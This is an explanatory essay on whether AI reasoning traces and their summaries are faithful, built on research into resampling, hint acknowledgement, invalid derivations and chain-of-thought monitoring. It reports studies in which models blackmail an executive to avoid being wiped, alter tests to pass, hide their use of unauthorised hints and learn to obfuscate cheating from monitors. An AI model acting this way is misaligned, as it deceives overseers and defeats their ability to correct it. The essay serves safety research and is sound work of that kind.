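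Taken literally, the notice is true. The system did refuse, and most of the refusals cited unsteady income. Income also affected the result, because without those four attempts approval would have won by 3 to 2. The notice omits the two attempts that cited the postcode, the three approvals and the request for documents. It also implies, in Grice's sense, that income was the only reason that counted and that the decision wasn't in much doubt. An applicant who believes this might spend a year trying to steady their income when it would have been worth sending a few more documents first.

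Whether the postcode mattered depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. If the bank deletes the two attempts that cited it, refusal still leads by 4 to 3, and the postcode seems not to have changed the outcome. But if those two attempts had ended in approval instead, approval would have led by 5 to 4, which would mean the postcode decided the outcome. The second comparison is closer to what the applicant wants to know, because an attempt that couldn't use the postcode would still have ended in some decision.

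Nobody can tell from the record that both would have ended in approval, though. If each of the two had behaved like the other eight, of which three approved, the chance that both approved would be

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{8}\right)^2 = \tfrac{9}{64} \approx 14\%$$

There is a further 9% chance that one approves and the other asks for documents, which leaves a tie at four each. These figures are rough at best, because the system also had the postcode in the other eight attempts and might have used it without mentioning it. To find out, the bank would have to remove the postcode from the application and run the system again, preferably many times.

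### A test for truthful simplification

The gas law, the nitrogen model and the loan all suggest the same test. A simplification is truthful for a given question if restoring the missing material would not change the examiner's answer to it. In symbols, a shortened account $S$ of a full record $R$ is truthful for a question $q$ when

$$a(q, S) = a(q, R)$$

where $a$ stands for the answer that a competent examiner gives after reading the text in question. The notice passes for some questions and fails for others:

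| Question | Answer from the notice | Answer from all ten attempts | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system refuse the loan? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which reason did the refusals cite most often? | Unsteady income | Unsteady income | Yes |
| Did any attempt count the postcode against the applicant? | Apparently not | Yes, two did | No |
| Did the attempts largely agree? | Apparently | No, only six of ten refused | No |
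| Would the applicant have got the loan if the system had ignored the postcode? | Apparently not | Unclear without a rerun | No |

An account can be short and still avoid these failures. The bank could have written: "Six of ten attempts refused, four citing unsteady income and two citing postcode. Three approved and one asked for documents." Those twenty words pass on every question in the table, even though they leave out all the actual reasoning.

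Sullivan considers a similar rule, which she adapts from the philosopher Michael Strevens and calls elimination. If $b$ is the original system, $X$ its inputs and $Y$ any set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then the explanation passes when

$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

so that removing those inputs leaves the decision as it was. Elimination is useful for finding out what drove a decision, but it depends on what one removes. Suppose the bank treats the ten attempts as inputs to the vote and removes the two that cited the postcode. Refusal still wins, so the bank might conclude that it was entitled to leave them out. If the bank instead removes the postcode from the application, the result could change. And even if the decision survived both removals, an examiner who asked whether the system ever held the postcode against the applicant would still get the wrong answer from the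 notice. The examiner's question therefore has to be part of the test.

Sullivan also discusses a looser standard, under which an explanation only has to give the same decisions as the original system. A rule such as "refuse when income is unsteady" might match the system's decisions for every applicant the bank has seen. But if the unsteady earners all happened to live in the same few postcodes, the match would not show whether the system was using income or postcode.

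The test for truthful simplification has practical limits. Somebody with access to the full record has to carry it out, and the applicant doesn't have it. A developer could do it on a sample of cases, or an outside evaluator could. Questions also change. Grice compares information to money, in that people often hand it over without knowing what the recipient will use it for. A summary that satisfies this year's questions may fail next year's, and if the bank has deleted the ten attempts by then, nobody can restore them. (Whether a bank owes the applicant reasons, and how full they must be, is also a legal matter, and the law may set a different standard.)

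The test has a more serious limit. It compares a summary with the record, which may be wrong about the system, as with a hidden bias in the résumé decisions. A summary can then pass the test and still be false. Only experiments on the system can detect such an error, including those that measure how an omitted step affects the answer.

### How a full record can mislead

A complete record can still give a false impression. If each of the ten attempts runs to 4,000 words, a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute would need two hours and forty minutes to read them all. With only twenty minutes, the reviewer would get through the first attempt and a quarter of the second. If both cite unsteady income, the reviewer will probably report that the postcode played no part, a mistake the twenty-word version would have prevented.

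The test can cover this case if the right answer is the one a competent examiner would give after reading and understanding the whole record. A short account or a full record fails if its reader reaches a different answer, which can happen with a full record when the reader runs out of time or attention. Programs read much faster than people, but they can also miss things, as the jury of OpenAI models did when it had the complete text of the security analyses.

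In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin makes the stronger claim that a model ought to neglect some features, because too much information hides the patterns needed for understanding. In the loan case, the pattern is the split of six, three and one, and a reader with all 40,000 words still has to work it out by counting.

Extra material can also create a false impression directly. Grice notes that listeners who are told more than they need may assume the extra information has a point. In another of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark is true, but it makes the friend sound dishonest. Similarly, a chain of thought might include a check for fraud that finds no sign of it. A loan officer who reads that passage may wonder why fraud came up and treat the applicant with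 suspicion, although the check may have been one item on a routine list.

A second reviewer with more time, or a simple text search, could find the two postcode attempts that the first reviewer missed, but only if the bank has kept them.

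## Do the parts left out matter to the answer?

Even if the second reviewer finds the two attempts that cited the postcode, only reruns could show whether the postcode changed the decision. Researchers have done such reruns for many chains of thought, in some cases sentence by sentence. They found that a tidied account can easily omit the few steps that changed the answer, but that some influences on the answer don't appear even in the full text.

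### Running the model again from a chosen sentence

Macar and colleagues object to the common practice of explaining a model's decision from a single chain of thought. One chain is only a sample, and a reader can't tell from it which sentences change the outcome and which merely accompany it. In their résumé experiment, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a no 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

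Their alternative is resampling: they cut the chain just before a sentence and generate the remainder 100 times, recording each outcome. In some runs, the model writes a sentence with much the same meaning as the original. The researchers set those aside and compare the rest with runs that keep the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

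Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, $A$ is the outcome with the original, and $A'$ is the outcome after a replacement with a different meaning. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

They used this method on a test in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at an invented consulting firm. It reads in the company's email that an executive is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. They collected 20 reasoning chains ending in blackmail from each of four open models. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive.

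Under plain resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important, partly because models often return to an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed. So the researchers removed the idea each time it came back, counted the removals, and compared outcomes only once it was completely gone. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003, which for a yes-or-no outcome near even odds would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had a larger effect.

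The experiment does not support the claim that the model blackmailed the executive in order to survive. A summary of one of these chains could easily make that claim, because the model wrote as much. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation played no part. They measured only text and outcomes, in one scenario, and something inside the network could have mattered without affecting the sentences about survival.

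The same researchers found that the way an experimenter edits a chain affects the result. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical objections. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced during resampling. The model's own sentences also changed the final outcome far more. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit the context. Experiments that use handwritten sentences may therefore underestimate how much the text matters.

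That caution applies to *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted false steps into chains of reasoning and had six open models continue them. One kind of false step restated a multiple-choice question with the labels shifted by one, so that option A became option B. A model that took the step into account would either correct it openly and keep its conclusion, or follow it and change its conclusion to match. On hard science questions, QwQ-32B did one or the other 40% of the time when the false step read like ordinary reasoning, and 69% of the time when it read like a second thought. Most of the other comparisons also showed a higher rate for second thoughts. The researchers suggest that a change of direction prompts the model to reexamine the problem. If so, new text has some of its greatest influence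 at the turns and second thoughts that a tidy version usually removes.

### What one step adds

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by how much it changes the probability of the final answer. They borrow the term *advantage* from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the prompt and all the reasoning so far, and $a_t$ is the next step. $V(s_t)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s_t$, ends with the answer it originally gave. $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same probability after $a_t$ is added. The formula compares $a_t$ with what the model would typically have written at that point, which might include a similar step.

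The main example comes from a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model writes that maybe "I made an error in the problem setup" and that it will check again. At step 305, it writes that maybe "my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both self-checks begin with "Alternatively, maybe", and a reader would have little reason to rank one above the other.

The first check left the probability of the final answer where it was, so its advantage was zero. The second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of the point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%:

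$$A \approx 0.94 - 0.52 = 0.42$$

Before step 305, 26 of 50 resamples reached the original answer, so the model was almost as likely to reach a different one. After that step, 47 of 50 reached the original answer.

Most of the data came from small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, run without extended thinking. The researchers took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten answers to each problem, for a total of 1,800 answers per model. They then resampled 50 times from every step. For the smallest model, they repeated this with extended thinking on three of the benchmarks, leaving out the longest answers because they required too much computation.

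They wanted to count any step that moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. Fifty resamples are too few to do this one step at a time, because chance alone produces differences of about that size when the odds are near even. They therefore looked at the whole chain for places where the probability jumped and stayed at its new level. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that the jump was larger than ten points.

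Consequential steps were rare. They made up about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's answers without extended thinking, and the share was lower with extended thinking. Answers to the hardest problems nearly always had at least one, while many answers to easy problems had none.

Sometimes no step in the reasoning changes the outcome, because the model was already likely to reach the answer. With extended thinking on, the share of answers in which the model was more likely than not to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. In those cases, an editor could cut much of the reasoning without removing a step that changed the outcome.

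Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, saw a similar split inside a network. They had a 4-billion-parameter model judge whether requests for music playlists were harmful, and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. Where the final judgement depended on the reasoning, the flawed step shifted the model's internal representation of safety for several steps afterwards. Where it didn't, the shift was small and soon faded. (They sorted the cases by whether errors in the reasoning changed the output, so some difference was to be expected.)

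### Why cutting by appearance is risky

If the wording of a step showed how much it mattered, an editor could keep the important 2% and delete much of the rest. Du and colleagues tested whether it does by having other language models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, read the text and rate every step.

The researchers could only estimate which steps were consequential, so even a perfect judge couldn't get a perfect score. To find the highest achievable score, they split the resamples in half and checked how well one half predicted the result of the other. The best judge reached about a ninth of that score on problems from five of the benchmarks and about a sixth on the remaining one. It still beat guessing, and larger judges did better than smaller ones.

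The researchers then trained the judges for the task. The trained judges reached roughly half the ceiling on wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones. When the stronger of these judges ranked the steps in correct answers to familiar kinds of problem, only 8% to 16% of the steps they placed in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%.

Wrong answers may be easier for judges partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer, which a judge can recognise without understanding much else. Training larger judges brought little further improvement, but none of the judges was a leading model, so a stronger one might do better.

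Hesitation and repeated checking are poor candidates for cutting, though an editor who judges steps by appearance will usually cut them first. In the correct answers of the smallest model without extended thinking, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were consequential more often than other kinds of step, although most individual examples changed nothing. In the geometry problem, a tidy version would give point A its correct coordinates, and the reader would not learn that the model had the sign wrong for hundreds of steps. That version fails the test of truthful simplification for an examiner who wants to know how close the model came to a different answer.

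Deleting steps because they have no measured advantage is also unsafe. Du and colleagues describe a model working out a logical expression that it always solves. The model calculates the same intermediate result in every rerun, so the step that states this result has zero advantage. The answer may still depend on that step, and a proof without it would have a gap.

Deletion experiments have the opposite problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing one step at a time, while leaving the rest of the chain in place, was uninformative, apparently because long chains repeat themselves and a model can recover an important result from another passage. An editor who tested each step this way might conclude that none was needed and delete every copy of an important result.

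Cutting reasoning can work when someone measures how committed the model is to an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the answer at the end of each step. Models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer suddenly, often in one step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability of the answer unchanged. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise this point from the network's activations and stopped the reasoning there, which shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

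This is a good argument against assuming that every word of a chain contributes to the answer, but a weaker one for deleting words already written. After a model has settled on an answer, its chain may still include a doubt that the test is real or a plan to do something else next, and either could matter to an examiner. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which an editor with only the text doesn't have.

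All of this evidence is narrow. Resampling requires running a model thousands of times for a single chain, so researchers tend to use small open models. Du and colleagues worked almost entirely on mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two answers match. It's much harder to tell whether two business plans or legal opinions reach the same conclusion, and the 2% figure may not carry over to them.

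### Influences that the full text omits

Even the full text of a model's reasoning often omits things that influenced its answer. In Anthropic's 2025 hint experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used only 25% of the time. Some of the hints ought to have concerned an examiner, such as a statement in the prompt that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude acknowledged using hints of this kind 41% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 19% of the time.

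The researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to choose it on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic also tried to make Claude rely more on its chain of thought by training it on hard mathematics and programming problems, again rewarding only the results. Mentions of hints at first rose, by 63% in relative terms on one test, then levelled off at 28% on that test and 20% on another.

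Newer models do better, although estimates of the improvement vary. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with six different hints, all favouring a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

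How often models acknowledged a hint's influence depended heavily on the kind of hint. They did so 35.5% of the time when the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it cited a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it gave an answer obtained through unauthorised access. An examiner reading these chains of thought would find more evidence of rule-breaking than of undue deference.

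DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young doesn't take the higher score as evidence that the model became more candid, because his hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and his judging program used a broader definition of acknowledgment. A different method of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. Any single percentage for faithfulness therefore depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined.

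Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user would read. He searched both for words associated with the hint, which is a cruder method than using a judge, but the gap was large:

| Model | Hint words in the chain of thought | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
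| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

This is the most direct measurement here of what a final answer leaves out. An examiner who read only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would have found no mention of the hints, which appeared in nine out of ten of its chains. The final answer also doesn't reliably summarize the chain. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a chain, then let the model either answer at once or explain itself first. On hard science questions, explaining first changed the answer in about 30% of cases for most models, so the models were still reasoning when they appeared to be reporting their conclusions.

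Mentioning a hint doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning mattered. Du and colleagues gave their smallest model, with extended thinking on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Adding a hint to the prompt that the writer was not in the wrong raised the share of answers siding with the writer from 37% to 95%. The share of reasoning chains containing a consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. In most of the other chains with the hint, the hint had made the answer so likely that no step changed the odds by much, including any step that mentioned the hint.

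Macar and colleagues found that a hint can also affect a model's answer through its written reasoning, even when that reasoning never mentions the hint. They selected 40 questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a wrong answer, and for each question they chose a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. They then copied the opening of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it.

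These two results are compatible. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could push every rerun towards the same answer. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, leaving only its effect on the text. They call the result "nudged reasoning". The hint influences which facts the model recalls and whether it backtracks, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning produced with the hint. No sentence has to be a lie, so a monitor that looks for lies might find nothing.

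Their résumé study suggests a way to find such influences. The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but it said different things about the same résumé under different names. Describing a candidate as overqualified, for example, tended to push the decision towards a no. The researchers generated 500 chains for each résumé and name. On average, differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between candidates with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of white men, though the pattern was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The pattern appeared only across many chains, and summaries that kept only "the main reason" might have blurred it.

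Hints are an artificial test because examiners rarely know the hidden influence in advance, and real prompts don't normally contain a false answer key. Reasoning text that omits something can also still be useful for monitoring, which doesn't require complete faithfulness.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A chain can also mislead by giving a derivation that doesn't support its answer. This is hard to measure in ordinary prose because no program can check every step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities a correct solution must use.

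In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ, the ileum. The numbers are unrealistic because the program chooses them. To find the number of organs in one manatee, the solution should add 21 glands and 18 ilea. A chain that adds 21 manatees and 18 ilea does correct arithmetic and gets the same total, but its derivation is invalid because it adds animals to organs.

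The researchers trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid derivation rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Just over half of those 750 derivations contained no error of form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare each step with the problem to notice anything wrong.

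The experiment also casts doubt on tidiness as a sign of good reasoning. Models trained on the shortest valid solutions almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need, and earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions that calculated everything in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its solutions had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

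The researchers then kept the text of each problem but asked the original model about a different quantity. In larger problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The extra steps mostly led towards the quantity the original question had asked for. The model seems to have learned a route that was usually the shortest, rather than learning to work out what each question required. So a chain without dead ends doesn't show that the model understood the problem.

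Text can help a model even when it makes no sense to a reader. When the researchers scrambled roughly the first third of each training solution, the model still got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, even though none of its solutions was valid. A model trained to answer without any working got 25% right.

Puduppully and colleagues draw a limited conclusion. They show that a model can produce plausible but invalid reasoning without any incentive to deceive, and that it does so more often as problems become less familiar. They didn't measure whether the text reflected the network's computation, and an invalid derivation doesn't prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the network. Their models are also tiny by current standards.

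### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with the computation itself. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum while another, running in parallel, computes its last digit. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the last digit is 5, and the number ending in 5 that fits the estimate is 95.

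When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is valid and would satisfy anyone who wanted to check the result, but it isn't how Claude did the sum. There is no sign that Claude was hiding anything. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal way of doing it.

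The explanation presents a single sequence of steps, though the network used parallel paths. It resembles a summary that merges several attempts into one argument, except that an examiner has no fuller text to consult, because the parallel paths were never in words.

Claude gave that explanation afterwards, so by itself it is weak evidence about chains of thought, but Anthropic found similar mismatches in written reasoning. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no evidence of. When given a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that would lead to it.

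*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind these examples, explains how the researchers traced them. They built a substitute for parts of the network from components that are easier to interpret, and mapped how those components affect one another. Because the substitute is imperfect, they tested its predictions on the original model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas" with Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento.

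Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small part of what the network was doing. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and do not estimate how common they are. At the time, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work, and Anthropic expected to need better methods to analyse chains of thought thousands of words long.

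## What happens when a model is trained or told to make its reasoning look clean?

The models in those experiments left influences out of their reasoning without being asked to. A developer can also train or prompt a model to produce reasoning that looks clean. Such training can improve the model's behaviour, but it can also change only the text of the reasoning.

### Why honest work and hidden cheating earn the same reward

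Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks. At first an attempt earns one point if the code passes the tests. The developer then adds a condition, that a monitor reading the chain of thought must find nothing suspicious in it. On one hard task the model makes sixteen attempts (the numbers are invented):

| Attempts | What the model did | What the chain of thought showed | Reward before | Reward after |
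|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Solved the task | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Cheated | The plan to cheat | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cheated | Nothing suspicious | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Failed | Honest work | 0 | 0 |

The formula that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero compares each reward with the average of the group. Before the change, all twelve passing attempts have an advantage of about +0.58, whatever their chains reveal. Training then encourages cheating, but it has no reason to change how openly the model writes about it. After the change, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the four solutions and the two hidden cheats each get

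$$A_i = \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.48} \approx +1.3$$

The other ten attempts get about −0.8. Training now makes honest solutions and hidden cheating more likely, and it pushes equally hard towards both.

Whether the model learns to solve the task honestly or to hide its cheating depends on how easy each is to learn. If the task is too hard for the model, sixteen attempts may not include a single honest solution, and training can then reinforce only hidden cheating. The monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the alarms which change took place.

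### OpenAI's experiment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI tried this. The researchers first measured how much the chain of thought helps a monitor by having GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, watch a new reasoning model while it trained on programming tasks. In nearly every task, the new model could use one of two tricks it had found to pass the tests without doing the work. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could check what the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 60% of this cheating when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought, with only slightly more false alarms.

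In the second part, the researchers trained a less advanced model to repair small programs that failed some of their tests. They told it not to change the tests, but it was able to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed the tests but failed once they undid the model's changes to them. This time the monitor saw only the chain of thought. With no pressure on its reasoning, the model cheated more and more as training went on, but it wrote openly about doing so. Halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost every case.

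The researchers then trained the model again and rewarded an attempt only if the program passed and the monitor raised no alarm. Early in training, the model solved more tasks honestly than the one trained without the monitor, and cheated no more often. With further training, it still cheated less than that model, but at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. The chains of thought had come to read like ordinary work on the problem.

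Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject suspicious attempts and have the model retry, up to 32 times. Midway through training, the unpressured model often failed to produce any acceptable attempt, which is inconvenient but lets the developer see that something is wrong. The pressured model always got an attempt through. But from about a quarter of the way into training, a fast-growing share of its accepted attempts involved cheating, while the unpressured model's share stayed low.

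A developer who applies a little pressure to get the early gains usually can't tell when to stop. The researchers could see when the model began to hide its cheating only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating independently. Most real tasks have no such check, so a developer would see a model that passes more tests and never triggers the monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises against strong pressure on chains of thought and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure.

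Showing users a separate summary doesn't fully remove this pressure. Baker and colleagues point out that if the developer trains on which answers users prefer after reading the summaries, the model is still under some pressure to produce reasoning that summarises well.

The experiment is a limited guide to current systems. The cheating was very simple, and the monitor would have caught much of it if it had also seen the model's actions. More complicated misbehaviour may require a model to reason about it in writing, which would make it harder to hide. But models have since become much better at working without written reasoning, which weakens that protection.

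### Accidental training in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic later found that they had exposed chains of thought to the reward by mistake.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some of them, the reward code included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

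Anthropic does not know whether this changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. In one partly reassuring test, the model did no worse at mathematics when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words. But this test can't detect whether the model habitually leaves things out of its reasoning.

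The company also says that pressure on the chain of thought can carry over from older models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A preference for clean text could therefore have passed from one model to the next without anyone rewarding it again.

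Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts two earlier cases. Another technical error had exposed a much smaller number of chains, under 0.01%, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Opus 4's chains had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood, a group that researches AI safety, thinks that someone who checked 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have found the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is

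$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For the smaller error, the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching it. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test that changes the chain of thought, leaves everything else in the episode alone, and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

Redwood is less worried about these models than about what the errors suggest for later ones, when mistakes could be far more dangerous and AI systems may do much of the development work. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting it had not been a top priority. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. He also guesses that training is largely responsible, but that the errors are not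 the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, so that training on answers carries over to the reasoning.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that a new automated system had found accidental grading of chains of thought in its past training. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

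Redwood Research saw OpenAI's analysis before publication, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. The grading models gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the chain of thought, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected. The reviewer wrote that this removed 80% of the extra worry caused by the news of the accidental grading.

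The remaining worry is that training discouraged rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that in one in a thousand of those, the model wrote that it wanted power, and that the grader marked it down only then. That would be about 1.5 attempts in every 100,000 (the review prints a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake), too few to show up in any average. Even a 1% difference from seeing the chain of thought would go unnoticed, because two versions of a grader with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway. But training runs are so large that even penalties this rare might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals.

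OpenAI had run experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and none noticeably changed the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the text sounds. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but thought that a rare admission might be much more sensitive to grading. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other alarming things at perhaps 3%, and thought that if the model tried to do damage, its chain of thought would probably still reveal it.

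How reassuring this is also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company was reporting selectively. The size of the training run, which greatly affects the calculation, is a commercial secret.

### Rewarding short reasoning

Penalizing long reasoning seems safer than penalizing bad thoughts, because a length penalty ignores the content. Developers also have a strong reason to use one, since every token of reasoning costs money and takes time. Baker and colleagues warned that a length penalty might move reasoning from the text into the network's activations, but they had not yet seen this become a problem.

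Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of shortening the reasoning of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

- A fixed limit cuts off any attempt that runs too long, which leaves attempts that are already short under no pressure.
- A target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", comes with a penalty for missing it in either direction.
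- A relative reward favours correct attempts that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

They trained the models on competition mathematics and then tested them on other tasks. For faithfulness, they asked whether the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. Another model saw one patient's record and the original model's answer, for example, and had to predict its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the chain of thought and then with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the shares of correct predictions, the score is

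$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

If the chain raises correct predictions from 70% to 80%, for instance, it has removed a third of the errors and scores 33%.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training. In Olmo3-7B, training with targets in the prompt made the chains about 70% shorter and lowered the score from 38.4% to about 21%. But the relative reward made Qwen3-8B's chains 65% shorter and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so a short chain can evidently contain what the reader needs.

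Most of the losses came from the models becoming less consistent, so no explanation could have predicted their answers well. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for about half the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but a reader who relied on that would often have predicted its answers wrongly. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

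The researchers also tested whether a monitor could tell when something in the prompt had influenced the model. When the prompt revealed what a user wanted to hear, even very short reasoning chains usually showed that the model had taken it into account. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on a 0-to-1 scale.

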